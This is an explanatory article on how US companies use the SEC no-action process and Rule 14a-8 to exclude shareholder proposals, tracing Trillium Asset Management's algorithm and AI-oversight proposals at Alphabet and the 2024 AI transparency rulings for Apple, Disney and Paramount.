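# Trillium Asset Management and the SEC no-action process for AI shareholder proposals

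## How can a US company keep a shareholder proposal off its ballot?

Trillium Asset Management is an investment firm in Boston that files shareholder proposals at companies whose stock its clients own. These are resolutions that a shareholder asks a company to put to a vote at its annual meeting. Nearly all are advisory, so the board may ignore the result. In the 2020s Trillium filed proposals asking Alphabet, the parent of Google, to disclose more about its algorithms and to make a board committee responsible for artificial intelligence. Companies that dislike such requests have long been able to keep them off the ballot through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets.

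Joan Bavaria founded Trillium in 1982, under the name Franklin Research & Development, for clients who wanted to invest in line with their values. Perpetual, an Australian financial group, agreed to buy it in 2020. Trillium reports that it managed $3.93 billion at the end of March 2026. That would have bought roughly a thousandth of Alphabet at that month's share prices, so Trillium has to persuade other shareholders if it wants to influence a company of that size. It considers pressing companies on environmental, social and governance questions part of its mission, because it believes this can protect the value of its clients' shares or benefit other people. Trillium says that in 1995 it became the first investment manager to file a resolution on sexual orientation, at Johnson & Johnson. A more recent filing, Trillium (2026), concerned Alphabet's climate goals and the electricity data centres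 use.

### From filing to ballot

SEC Rule 14a-8 determines when a company must include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before a meeting to list the matters up for a vote. Most shareholders vote by proxy instead of attending, so a proposal left out of the proxy statement has little chance of passing. The first version of the rule dates from 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the SEC reasoned that a company misleads its shareholders if it leaves out a proposal it knows someone will raise. The rule remains in force, but ESG Dive reported that the SEC has drafted a proposal to rescind it.

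To get a proposal on a company's ballot, Trillium must first prove that it, or the client it files for, has owned enough of the company's stock for long enough. *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8*, a set of SEC amendments from 2020, sets out three ways to qualify: owning $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The proponent (the shareholder who files) must also promise to keep the stock until the meeting and offer times to talk with the company.

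Each proponent may submit one proposal per meeting. The proposal and its supporting statement may total no more than 500 words and must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Proponents nearly always write "shareholders request" rather than "the board shall" because state corporate law puts the board in charge of managing the company, and a binding instruction from shareholders is usually improper unless it amends the bylaws.

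If the proposal has a procedural fault that the proponent can fix, the company has 14 days to point it out, and the proponent then has 14 days to fix it. To exclude the proposal, the company must send its reasons to the SEC, with a copy to the proponent, at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. The company bears the burden of showing that an exclusion applies. The proponent may send a rebuttal.

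The rule requires only the 80-day notice, but for decades companies wrote it as a no-action request, a letter asking SEC staff to agree that the company could omit the proposal. Staff replied with a no-action letter. They could find "some basis" for the company's view and state that they would not recommend enforcement action if it left the proposal out, decline to agree, or express no view. They often gave little reasoning. Either side could ask staff to reconsider or to refer the matter to the commissioners, but neither request succeeded often. Staff have since withdrawn from this role, and Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) explains that they stopped sending even brief "no objection" replies in August 2026. Companies must still give the 80-day notice.

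A no-action letter gave the SEC staff's informal view and did not bind the company, the shareholder or a judge. "Only a court," in the staff's words, can decide whether a company may exclude a proposal. A shareholder who wants that decision usually asks a federal district court for an emergency order before the company sends out its proxy materials, and a company can ask a court to declare in advance that its exclusion is lawful. The SEC can bring an enforcement case over an improper exclusion but very rarely does. In practice, most companies and proponents treated the staff's answer as final, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is understandable because the alternative was a lawsuit over a nonbinding vote, under a printing deadline.

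A proposal may also come off the ballot without any ruling. Proponents often withdraw when a company offers a concession, such as a new disclosure. In 2021, a record year, they withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals before a vote. The terms are often private and no central register of them exists, so a count of votes and no-action letters misses part of what proposals achieve.

If the company neither wins an exclusion nor makes a deal, it prints the proposal, usually with a statement of why the board opposes it. The proponent or a representative must then present the proposal at the meeting. If neither appears and they lack good cause, the company can refuse that proponent's proposals for the next two calendar years.

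### The ordinary business exclusion

Rule 14a-8 has 13 substantive grounds for exclusion. In recent years, companies have most often cited Rule 14a-8(i)(7), which covers matters "relating to the company's ordinary business operations". "Ordinary business" is a legal term that can include even large and unusual decisions, if they are the sort that corporate law leaves to managers.

The modern reading of the ordinary business exclusion comes from the SEC's 1998 release *Amendments to Rules on Shareholder Proposals*, which grew out of a dispute over employment. In 1992, SEC staff had let the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel exclude a proposal for a policy against discrimination based on sexual orientation. They also announced that they would treat every proposal about a company's general workforce as ordinary business, whatever social issue it raised. In 1998 the commissioners reversed that position,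 returned to judging case by case, and restated the exclusion's purpose, setting out two tests for it.

The first concerns subject matter. Some tasks are so basic to running a company from day to day that shareholders cannot practically oversee them. The SEC listed hiring and firing, decisions on production quality and quantity, and the choice of suppliers. However, a proposal on one of these subjects survives if it focuses on a social policy issue significant enough to "transcend the day-to-day business matters" and make a shareholder vote appropriate. The SEC gave workplace discrimination as an example.

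SEC staff have no fixed test for what counts as a significant policy issue. They appear to have given weight to press coverage, public debate and activity among legislators and regulators, and over the years they have changed their minds about whether tobacco, plant closings, executive pay and net neutrality qualify. They have also gone back and forth on whether the issue must matter to society at large or to the particular company. Staff Legal Bulletin 14L adopted the society-wide approach in 2021, and the SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M* (2025) restored the company-specific one.

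The second test is micromanagement, which can exclude a proposal even if its subject is important. A proposal fails if it probes "too deeply into matters of a complex nature" on which shareholders as a group could not make an informed judgment. Signs of this can include intricate detail, a fixed deadline, or a prescribed method for carrying out a complex policy. Some commenters feared that any detail would now disqualify a proposal. The SEC replied that proposals may seek a reasonable level of detail, and that timing can itself be a significant policy question where large differences are at stake. One year was too small a difference in a 1992 case, in which an appeals court let the chemical company DuPont exclude a proposal to speed up its planned phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer.

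Two hypothetical requests show how the tests apply to AI. In the first, a shareholder asks a company that builds AI models to publish a yearly report on the risks those models pose to the public and to the business. Deciding what products to build, and how, is everyday management, so the company has a fair argument on subject matter. The shareholder would answer that AI risk is a significant policy issue, and could cite press coverage, public debate and legislation, which staff have looked for in other cases. The company has only a weak argument on micromanagement, because the request specifies a topic and leaves the report's contents and conclusions to management.

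In the second, a shareholder asks the same company to train its next model only on licensed text, filter that text with a named tool and finish by 31 March. The company could exclude this proposal for micromanagement alone, because it sets the method and deadline for a technical job whose trade-offs few shareholders could judge from a 500-word statement. That is true even though the policy issue is just as important and the shareholder's concern may be the same as in the first. Phrasing the proposal as a request would not help.

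Changing the wording can make either proposal easier or harder to exclude. A request for a risk report that itemised every training dataset each quarter would start to look like a demand for intricate detail, while a request to assess whether licensing is feasible would leave the decision with management. Staff drew much the same distinction in 2019 guidance on climate proposals. They had allowed a company to exclude a request for yearly reporting on short-, medium- and long-term emissions targets in line with the Paris climate agreement, but had refused an exclusion where the proposal asked "if and how" a company planned to cut its contribution to climate change.

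Companies can exclude a loosely drafted proposal on a separate ground if it is so vague that nobody could tell what it requires. Even a carefully drafted proposal can lose in court. In *Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart* (2015), the proposal asked for a board committee to oversee whether the retailer should sell products that endanger public safety, meaning guns. A federal appeals court accepted that this raised significant policy issues but still allowed the exclusion, because choosing what to sell is the essence of a retailer's business. SEC staff agreed with the result but declined to adopt the court's two-part test, which requires an issue to be significant and, separately, to transcend ordinary business. An AI developer could use the court's reasoning to argue that decisions about its models are the core of its business.

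### Other grounds for exclusion

Five more grounds turn up in disputes over AI proposals:

- Economic relevance: the proposal concerns operations that make up less than 5% of the company's assets and less than 5% of its earnings and sales, and it has no other significant connection to the business.
- Substantial implementation: the company's existing policies and practices already meet the proposal's essential aim.
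- Duplication: another shareholder filed a proposal with the same main thrust earlier, and the company will print that one.
- Resubmission: shareholders voted on substantially the same subject within the past five calendar years, most recently within the past three, and the latest vote fell below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more.
- Procedural defects: the proponent filed late, wrote too much or, in an example from Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC*, did not supply sufficient proof of ownership.

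### What an advisory vote can do

Boards may ignore an advisory vote, but directors can lose votes in later elections if they do. In 2000, Institutional Shareholder Services, one of the two leading firms that advise large investors on voting, adopted a policy of generally recommending votes against directors whose companies fail to act on a proposal that won a majority. The other firm, Glass Lewis, expects some response from the board once support passes 30%. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that, among proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004, the share that companies carried out nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40%.

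Much weaker votes have also sometimes preceded change. In 1970 activists put two proposals to General Motors shareholders, and neither won 3% of the vote. Within months the company had appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social record. The votes may not have caused these changes, since the campaign around them had drawn wide publicity.

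At Alphabet, a proposal can receive a low percentage of the vote despite a good deal of support, because the company has dual-class shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 27.4% and 25.3% of the total voting power in April 2026. All directors and executive officers together held 54.3%, enough to defeat any proposal if they vote as a block.

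Alphabet's reported vote percentages understate support among shareholders outside Class B. In *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), the data vendor sec-api counted about 12.4 billion votes on each shareholder proposal that June. Class B shares carry 8.4 billion votes. If all of those went against a proposal, other shareholders cast about 4 billion, so even their unanimous support would have produced only 32%. A proposal to give each share one vote received 31.1%, or about 96% of the votes outside Class B. Trillium's climate proposal received 7.3%, or about 23% of those votes. These estimates lean high, because they assume that every Class B holder voted and sided with the board. Meta's reported percentages understate outside support in the same way, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also holds shares with extra votes.

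The low percentages also make proposals easier to exclude later, because the resubmission thresholds use the reported figure. At Alphabet's 2026 turnout, a proposal would need about 46% of the votes outside Class B to reach the 15% required after its second vote, and about 77% to reach the 25% required after a third. A proposal on oversight of the data used to train AI won 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026, the latter equal to perhaps 38% of outside votes. Alphabet could exclude it in 2027 because it fell short of the 15% required after two votes, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* overlooks that threshold and lists the proposal as free to return.

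## What happened when Alphabet tried to exclude Trillium's algorithm proposal in 2022?

On 1 February 2022, Alphabet asked SEC staff to agree that it could leave Trillium's proposal off the ballot because the proposal concerned ordinary business. Staff declined on 15 April, and the proposal won 19% of the vote. Three months before Alphabet's request, staff had rescinded guidance, issued since 2017, that had made such exclusions easier to get.

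### The guidance of 2017 to 2019

That guidance gave company boards a large say in which issues counted as significant. In *Shareholder Proposals* (2017), better known as Staff Legal Bulletin 14I (SLB 14I), SEC staff reasoned that because a board knows its company's business and owes duties to its shareholders, it was generally better placed than staff to make the first judgment on whether an issue took a proposal beyond ordinary business. Staff expected no-action requests to include the board's analysis. SLB 14J (2018) and SLB 14K (2019) developed the idea.

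Staff suggested in SLB 14J that a board might discuss how closely the proposal related to the company's core business, figures on the issue's financial effect, or whether anyone besides the proponent had asked for the same thing. The board could also argue that the company had already dealt with most of the problem. Staff called the difference between what the company had done and what the proponent wanted the "delta".

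In an example from SLB 14K, a shareholder asks a telecommunications company to disclose more about its customer privacy policy. The company points to its cybersecurity policy, which covers many of the same issues, and explains why the remaining difference is not significant to its business. A company could use this argument even if it hadn't done enough to claim that it had substantially implemented the proposal.

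A board analysis did not guarantee that staff would let a company exclude a proposal. Staff reported in 2019 that they had turned down some companies whose boards tried to explain away an earlier vote, for instance by noting that most shareholders had voted against the proposal. Still, under this approach, no subject was protected from exclusion at every company. Staff wrote that a climate proposal might raise a significant issue at an energy company but not at a software developer.

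Staff also interpreted micromanagement broadly. In SLB 14J they applied it to requests for reports, which a company could exclude if the report would be intricately detailed or would in substance impose a deadline or method. In SLB 14K they added that a proposal might micromanage by imposing a specific "strategy, method, action, outcome or timeline". Companies then excluded noticeably more climate proposals on this ground, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The Pendulum Swings (Far)* (2021).

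The 2017 bulletin, SLB 14I, also revived the economic relevance exclusion. Staff had rarely allowed companies to use it since 1985, when a federal court stopped Iroquois Brands, which had annual revenues of $141 million, from excluding a proposal about a product line with $79,000 in sales. The court relied partly on the proposal's ethical and social significance. Under the bulletin, a proponent who raised an ethical issue about a small part of a business had to connect it to a significant effect on the company.

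### What staff changed in November 2021

Staff withdrew all three bulletins on 3 November 2021, when they issued SLB 14L. They explained that judging significance company by company had drawn them into factual questions and had not produced "consistent, predictable results" (quoted in IR Impact's *SEC reveals new guidance on shareholder proposal exclusions*, 2021). From then on they would ask whether a proposal raised an issue with a broad societal impact, rather than focus on the "nexus" between the issue and the company, and they no longer expected a board analysis.

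This made a clear difference to proposals about employees. In 2020, staff had let the discount retailer Dollar General exclude a proposal about its workforce because the proponent had not shown that the issue was significant to the company. Staff cited that decision as an example and said they would no longer allow an exclusion for that reason alone if the issue had a broad societal impact. In the next season, they refused to let a company exclude a request that all its employees accrue paid sick leave, according to Skadden's *SEC Increases the Unpredictability of the Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* (2022). In 2018, staff had described proposals on general employee benefits as excludable.

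Staff also narrowed micromanagement as a ground for exclusion. A proposal could now ask for detail or suggest targets and timeframes, as long as it let management decide how to reach the goal. Staff would consider how well investors understood the subject, how much data existed and how thoroughly the public had debated it. If a proposal drew on a well-established national or international framework, staff might take that as a sign that shareholders could judge the proposal.

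Part of this change began under the old guidance. In March 2021 staff refused to let the oil company ConocoPhillips exclude a request for emissions targets, because the proposal did not impose a method for meeting them. Gibson Dunn considered that decision inconsistent with the staff's position in other recent seasons. Staff later cited the decision in SLB 14L as an example of how they would now judge micromanagement.

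### What Trillium asked for

In its proposal, reproduced in Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet, Inc* (2022), Trillium asked the company to "go above and beyond its existing disclosures" about its algorithms by providing more figures and description. Trillium suggested that Alphabet could disclose how it uses algorithms to target and deliver advertisements, how often those systems make errors, and how they affect what users say and experience, but left the exact disclosures to management. Trillium also mentioned technical standards from the Mozilla Foundation and researchers at New York University, which Alphabet could consider or ignore.

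Much of the supporting text described what legislators were doing. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have required companies to offer a version of their products that ran on an "input-transparent" algorithm. A bill in Washington, D.C. would have required companies to audit their algorithms for discriminatory effects. At least 17 states considered general AI bills or resolutions in 2021, and four enacted them. The European Union's proposed Digital Services Act would have required platforms to give researchers and authorities access to records of how they targeted advertisements.

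Trillium then cited Alphabet's own record. Black video creators had sued Alphabet and YouTube in 2020, alleging racial discrimination. The news outlet The Markup had found that Google Ads blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of the social and racial justice terms it examined. A New Zealand Royal Commission had found that YouTube content radicalised the man who murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019. Trillium also wrote that Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, after her research found that the company's technology could perpetuate racism and sexism.

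These claims come from one party to a dispute, and Trillium had no room in 500 words to give the other side. They were still legally useful. The bills helped show that algorithmic harm mattered to society at large, which is what staff considered under SLB 14L. One of the bills dates from December 2021, so Trillium must have finished the text after the new bulletin came out. The lawsuit and the findings about YouTube and Google Ads tied the issue to Alphabet, which would have helped under the old approach.

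The proposal would still have been more vulnerable to exclusion in 2019. Trillium asked Alphabet to go beyond its existing disclosures, which conceded that some existed and would have invited a delta analysis. Alphabet could have described what it already published, and its board could have argued that whatever else the proposal requested was insignificant. Trillium faced less risk of exclusion for micromanagement under either set of guidance, because nearly every specific item in its request was a suggestion.

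### The ruling and the vote

The SEC's *2021-2022 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Responses*, a chart of that season's decisions, lists ordinary business as the only ground for exclusion in Alphabet's request and "Include" as the outcome. In that decision, staff did not endorse Trillium's account of Alphabet's algorithms or advise shareholders to vote for the proposal.

SLB 14L made Trillium's task easier, but Alphabet might have lost without it. Governance Intelligence's *Alphabet faces vote on ‘anticompetitive practices’ oversight report* (2021) reports that in April 2021, when the old bulletins were still in force, the company had failed to exclude a request for a report on how its board oversaw the risks of anticompetitive practices. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Request for Reconsideration of April 9, 2020 Decision* (2020) shows that a year earlier, staff let Alphabet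 exclude that conservative group's request for a study of the risks to the company of not adding protection against viewpoint discrimination. Because Alphabet lost one case and won the other under the same guidance, it is hard to be confident about how staff would have ruled on Trillium's proposal under it.

Some of the investors who filed proposals at Alphabet in 2022 had tried to talk to the company first. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, which publicised that year's proposals, reported that investors had spent several years trying to discuss privacy, misinformation and discrimination with Alphabet, and that the company had often not responded. If so, a place on the ballot mattered more to them than it would have at a company willing to negotiate.

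Trillium estimates that the 19% result amounted to 56% support among outsiders, meaning shareholders other than the insiders whose extra votes dominate Alphabet's elections. The two figures are consistent if insiders gave the proposal no support and outsiders cast about a third of the votes, which is close to the share of votes from outside Class B at the 2026 meeting. The 56% depends on whom Trillium counts as an outsider, but even a somewhat lower figure would mean that around half of ordinary investors' votes went against the board. Trillium filed a similar proposal the next year and won 17%.

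### How other companies fared that season

Alphabet challenged nine proposals in 2022 and lost every time. Six of its requests relied at least partly on the ordinary business exclusion. In the others, it argued that it had already implemented the proposal, that the text was misleading or vague, or that earlier proposals on the subject had won too few votes.

Meta did little better with the seven proposals it challenged. Staff required it to include five. It excluded one because the proponent had not met the ownership requirements, and it withdrew its request about the seventh. None of its ordinary business arguments succeeded. For example, staff rejected one against a proposal from Mercy Investment Services, as well as Meta's claim that the proposal had failed to win enough support in two earlier votes.

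Trillium faced five challenges that season. Besides the Alphabet case, it defeated ordinary business arguments from the pharmacy chain CVS, the insurer Travelers and the discount retailer TJX. Travelers also raised three other grounds, including that the proposal would make it break the law, but SEC staff accepted none of them. A procedural challenge by the trucking company J.B. Hunt ended without a ruling.

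Companies elsewhere still won a fair number of these arguments. The chart covers requests that staff received from October 2021 to March 2022, and it gives these totals for ordinary business, leaving out requests that companies withdrew and proposals that staff let them exclude on another ground:

| Company | Staff accepted the argument | Staff rejected it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alphabet | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 0 | 3 |
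| Amazon | 3 | 3 |
| All others | 17 | 46 |
| Total | 20 | 58 |

Amazon's three successes were against the AFL-CIO Reserve Fund (which belongs to the largest US federation of unions), a trust that provides medical benefits to retired car workers, and the individual investor James McRitchie. The chart gives the ground for each decision but not the reasoning, so "ordinary business" could mean that staff found the subject too routine or the request too detailed. Both were still possible because SLB 14L kept both tests but changed how staff applied them.

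Amazon also kept a proposal from the Domini Impact Equity Fund off its ballot, this time as a duplicate. It had argued that this proposal and a similar one from another shareholder, Thomas Dadashi Tazehozi, concerned ordinary business. SEC staff rejected that argument about Tazehozi's proposal, then let Amazon exclude Domini's because shareholders would already be voting on the subject.

### The dispute over SLB 14L

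Lawyers who advise companies disliked SLB 14L from the start. Gibson Dunn complained that staff had issued it after the 2022 season had begun, without their usual meeting with companies and proponents. It warned that staff would again decide which social issues mattered, and it predicted "open season" for environmental and social proposals. Skadden called broad societal impact "an inherently subjective standard" and expected judgments about it to change over time. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Issues New Guidance on Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals* noted that companies had excluded 38 environmental, social and governance proposals in the 2021 season, and predicted that the new policy would put significantly more on ballots.

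Supporters of the change thought the old guidance was the unpredictable one. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Resets the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2021), a defence of SLB 14L, argues that the earlier bulletins had made the process more complex, costly and subjective. It also argues that they had departed from rules adopted by the commissioners, which staff had no power to override. It dismisses warnings of a flood of inappropriate proposals as "the sky is falling" assertions. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, also said the new bulletin was consistent with the Commission's original intention.

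In principle, a society-wide test should be easier to predict than a company-specific one. Once staff have decided that an issue is significant, other companies that receive proposals on it can expect staff to treat it the same way, whereas a company-specific test requires a new judgment each time. But companies can make that prediction only if staff make clear which issues qualify. Staff moved towards this on 13 December 2021, when they resumed answering every request with a written letter. Since 2019, they had given many answers only as entries in a chart.

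The first season's results give the lawyers some support. Staff accepted the ordinary business argument against four of the seven National Center for Public Policy Research proposals on which they ruled, compared with 16 of 71 from everyone else. Seven is a small sample, and the group may have chosen more routine subjects or drafted its requests more tightly. But a company that assumed any proposal on a prominent social issue would now survive would have misjudged some of these cases.

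The claim that SLB 14L multiplied proposals is harder to assess from these rulings. Companies lost about three-quarters of the ordinary business arguments that staff decided, which would put more proposals on ballots even if shareholders filed no more than before. But the rulings don't show how many proposals shareholders filed because they expected to win, or how many companies put proposals on the ballot without challenging them because they expected to lose.

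Some critics went further and said a proposal no longer had to be relevant to the company at all. A House Financial Services Committee report made a version of this charge in December 2023, saying SLB 14L had removed "content-neutral guardrails" that let companies and investors consider a proposal's relevance. *Beyond the Pendulum* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) treats the charge as a misunderstanding of the rule.

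The critics had some grounds, since staff had said they would stop focusing on the nexus between issue and company, which Gibson Dunn traced back to the SEC's 1998 release. Yet the economic relevance exclusion remained in the rule. Staff had returned to their older reading of it, under which a proposal on a broad social or ethical issue had to relate to some business the company did, however small. Trillium's proposal would have met a much stricter standard, because Alphabet earns most of its money by using algorithms to place advertisements.

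The SEC's two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Elad Roisman, objected to SLB 14L. They accused the Commission of a "flavor-of-the-day regulatory approach" and argued that staff were spending public money on disputes with little connection to securities law. They said they were open to the commissioners ruling on no-action requests themselves, or to amending Rule 14a-8 so that neither the commissioners nor the staff took part.

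## How did AI proposals fare in 2023 and 2024?

Trillium got an AI proposal onto Alphabet's ballot in both years, but support fell from 17% in 2023 to 7.4% in 2024. In the 2024 season, Apple, Disney and Paramount each asked SEC staff to agree that the company could exclude a proposal for a report on its use of AI. Staff turned down all three, though they granted about two-thirds of the no-action requests they decided that season.

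### Trillium's two proposals at Alphabet

In 2023 Trillium Asset Management repeated its 2022 request about Alphabet's algorithms. It updated the supporting text to cite the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which the White House called for independent evaluators to check algorithms for discrimination, and the AI regulation that the European Union was then drafting. It also removed the reference to the lawsuit by Black video creators.

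Alphabet's board recommended a vote against every shareholder proposal in 2023. In its *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2023), board chair John Hennessy wrote that the company had been among the first to adopt AI principles and set up a structure for governing AI. Because the AI proposal went to a vote, Alphabet either did not challenge it at the SEC or failed to have it excluded.

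The 17% vote was high enough for Trillium to file the proposal again in 2024, though it would then have needed 25% to stay eligible. Trillium instead filed a proposal on a different subject.

In a 2024 proposal co-filed by Mercy Investment Services, Trillium asked Alphabet to state in the charter of the board's Audit and Compliance Committee that the committee was responsible for overseeing the company's AI activities and making sure that management fully carried out its AI Principles. These seven commitments, which Alphabet adopted in 2018, include avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and being accountable to people.

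Trillium argued that Alphabet had not lived up to them. The proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from an international network of investors, cites a *New York Times* report that Google was working on AI tools to give users life advice, a shift from its earlier caution. It also quotes a commentator who called the chatbot Bard "a mess" when Google connected it to users' email and files. The committee's charter already named data privacy, security, and civil and human rights, and Trillium thought AI was important enough to be added. Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), a letter to other shareholders, added that Microsoft had already written "responsible artificial intelligence" into a board committee's charter.

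Alphabet replied that its board and committees already oversaw AI as part of risk management. It called the amendment unnecessary because AI was "already subsumed within the broader risk assessment areas" in the charter. Katz and McIntosh (2024), two lawyers at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, noted in their column *Corporate Governance Update* that Alphabet never said it had successfully implemented the principles.

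Trillium and the two lawyers agreed that the amendment would make particular directors easier to hold responsible, even if the committee already oversaw AI. Trillium considered this an advantage, and suspected that the board opposed the amendment in order to limit its own liability. Katz and McIntosh considered it a risk for boards to weigh, because shareholders could single out committee members in campaigns and perhaps in lawsuits. EdenTree, an investment manager that supported the proposal, accepted that the audit committee already oversaw AI and wanted the charter to reflect this.

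On the same assumptions as for the 2022 vote, Trillium won about half of the outside vote in 2023 and a little over a fifth in 2024, a drop of more than half. Average support for all social proposals, a category that includes AI, also fell between those years, but only by about a fifth, from 17.2% to 13.5%, according to Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During the 2024 Proxy Season* (2024). Trillium's new request may have appealed to fewer investors, since it offered them no new information about Alphabet's AI.

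The SEC's *2023-2024 No-Action Responses Issued Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* lists no attempt by Alphabet to exclude the 2024 proposal. Its only entry for Alphabet, dated 20 February 2024, concerns a proposal from another firm, Zevin Asset Management, and the SEC's file on it (2024) shows that staff closed the matter as moot.

Alphabet could have argued to SEC staff that it had substantially implemented Trillium's proposal, which is roughly what it told shareholders, but staff would probably have rejected the argument. They accepted it in only a third of the cases they decided on it that season, and never for a social or environmental proposal.

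### The Apple and Disney letters

ChatGPT became prominent in late 2022, too late for shareholders to file proposals in response for the 2023 season, as Governance Intelligence pointed out. For the 2024 season, the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, part of the union federation's investment arm, asked Apple in September 2023 for a "transparency report" on its use of AI in its business and for any ethical guidelines it had adopted on the subject. In October the funds sent Disney a similar proposal, also asking how its board oversaw AI. Several New York City pension funds co-filed it.

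The supporting statements warned of biased employment decisions, mass layoffs, privacy breaches and "deep fake" media. Hollywood writers and performers had gone on strike that year, partly over AI. The funds supported them, arguing that companies should not train AI on copyrighted works or performers' likenesses without consent and payment.

In the SEC's file on its request (2024), Apple said that AI was integral to "virtually every one of its products", so the report could cover almost anything the company did, from product research to managing energy use in its buildings. It also argued that a company's choice of technology was ordinary business. Staff had previously let companies exclude proposals about smart electricity meters and fuel-cell vehicles, and Apple saw AI as another such technology. To show that its interest was not new, it cited a 1986 announcement that it had appointed a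 vice president of advanced technology.

Apple treated the other parts of the proposal the same way, arguing that ethical guidelines fell under general business ethics and that concerns about layoffs or biased hiring fell under workforce management. SEC staff had allowed companies to exclude proposals on both subjects. Apple conceded that some novel types of AI could raise significant policy issues in specific contexts, but said that a request covering every use of AI did not focus on any of those issues.

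Apple also argued that the proposal micromanaged the company by seeking information on "all the ways" it used AI, which it said shareholders could not assess without detailed knowledge of its operations. This argument is in tension with Apple's complaint that the request was too general. A broad question can require a long, detailed answer, but the funds had not asked for an inventory, and Apple could have chosen how much detail to give.

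Disney made nearly the same argument, as the SEC's file on its request (2024) shows. It added that making films and other artistic works involved complex copyright judgments, which its legal department already handled.

Segal Marco Advisors, which represented the funds, replied to Apple that AI had become a significant policy issue in its own right. It cited congressional hearings, ethical guidelines from governments and companies, and a database of nearly 1,200 AI incidents and controversies since 2009. Fifteen technology companies, not including Apple, had endorsed the White House's voluntary AI commitments.

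Segal Marco also cited earlier rulings in which staff had refused to let Amazon exclude two proposals on facial recognition in 2019 and Alphabet exclude Trillium's algorithm proposal in April 2022. The firm then linked each of the funds' concerns to an issue that staff already accepted as significant, such as employment discrimination, plant closures or privacy. On micromanagement, it explained that the funds had deliberately left "AI" undefined so that the board could decide what to report. They had asked Apple only to disclose any guidelines it had, not to adopt new ones.

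Staff answered both companies on 3 January 2024. In each letter they wrote that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company", and gave no further reasons.

Other companies could tell from this that a broad request for a report on AI would probably survive. Paramount's lawyers still wrote to the SEC on 30 January to seek to exclude a proposal from two New York City pension funds, whose request was almost word for word the one at Disney. They stressed that it made no exception for routine uses of AI that raised none of the funds' concerns. The SEC's file on Paramount (2024) shows that staff refused on 19 April in the same words.

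Staff didn't explain in the letters whether AI is a significant policy issue in itself or only counted here because the funds connected it to jobs, discrimination and privacy. If AI is significant in itself, a proposal about almost any use of it would pass the subject matter test. Otherwise, a proposal about the accuracy of a company's sales forecasting software, for example, could still be ordinary business. Staff also didn't say why the rulings on smart meters and fuel cells did not apply, or how much more detail the funds could have requested without micromanaging.

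The way a proposal frames its subject can decide whether a company may exclude it. Gerber and Adams's *Shareholder Proposal No-Action Requests in the 2023 Proxy Season* describes two proposals about the codes that payment companies use to identify sales at gun shops. Staff did not let a company exclude one that presented a new code as a way to curb crime, but did allow the exclusion of one that presented tracking as a threat to gun owners' rights. Gerber and Adams could only guess that staff saw a significant policy issue in the first but not the second.

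Apple's shareholders rejected the proposal, with about 37% of votes in favor. That was high for an AI proposal. Katz and McIntosh report that a number of AI disclosure requests that season received between 20% and 30%. Brandon Rees of the AFL-CIO had hoped for a settlement instead. He said in Reuters' *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* that the rulings could lead to agreements under which Apple and Disney would disclose as much as companies like Microsoft already did.

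### AI proposals at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

At least half a dozen companies received AI transparency proposals for the 2024 season. Perkins Coie's *Corp Fin Doesn't Grant No-Action Relief for "AI Transparency" Proposals* identifies the Apple and Disney letters as the first rulings on such proposals. The SEC's list for the season also has three entries for Amazon and two for Meta, but it does not give their subjects, and technology and media companies challenged many proposals unrelated to AI. For example, one of Amazon's entries concerned a report on living wages, and a second Paramount letter concerned charitable donations.

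Other AI proposals reached the ballot. The AFL-CIO asked Amazon to create a committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI. Amazon answered that its existing committees covered those risks and that none of its peers had a committee devoted to them.

Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft for a yearly report on the risks of misinformation spread or generated through AI. The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis usually favour requests for more disclosure, but both recommended voting against this one because they thought Microsoft already disclosed enough. Proponents withdrew a few other AI proposals after companies agreed to provide more information.

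### Why did companies start winning more often?

The 2021 bulletin, SLB 14L, stayed in force throughout both seasons. Even so, companies' success rate rose sharply. Gerber (2024), in *Shareholder Proposal No-Action Requests in the 2024 Proxy Season*, an article for Skadden, found that staff granted about 56% of requests in 2023 and more than two-thirds in 2024, leaving out those that companies withdrew. Lewis (2024), in *SEC No Action Statistics to May 1, 2024*, who directs the Shareholder Rights Group, arrived at roughly 68% for the later season. Gibson Dunn's figures are close to both and go back further:

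| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests submitted | 244 | 175 | 267 |
| Success rate, all grounds | 38% | 58% | 68% |
| Success rate, ordinary business | 26% | 50% | 67% |
| Success rate, substantial implementation | 15% | 26% | 33% |

The overall rate had been 71% in 2021, the last season before SLB 14L, so by 2024 companies were nearly back to that rate.

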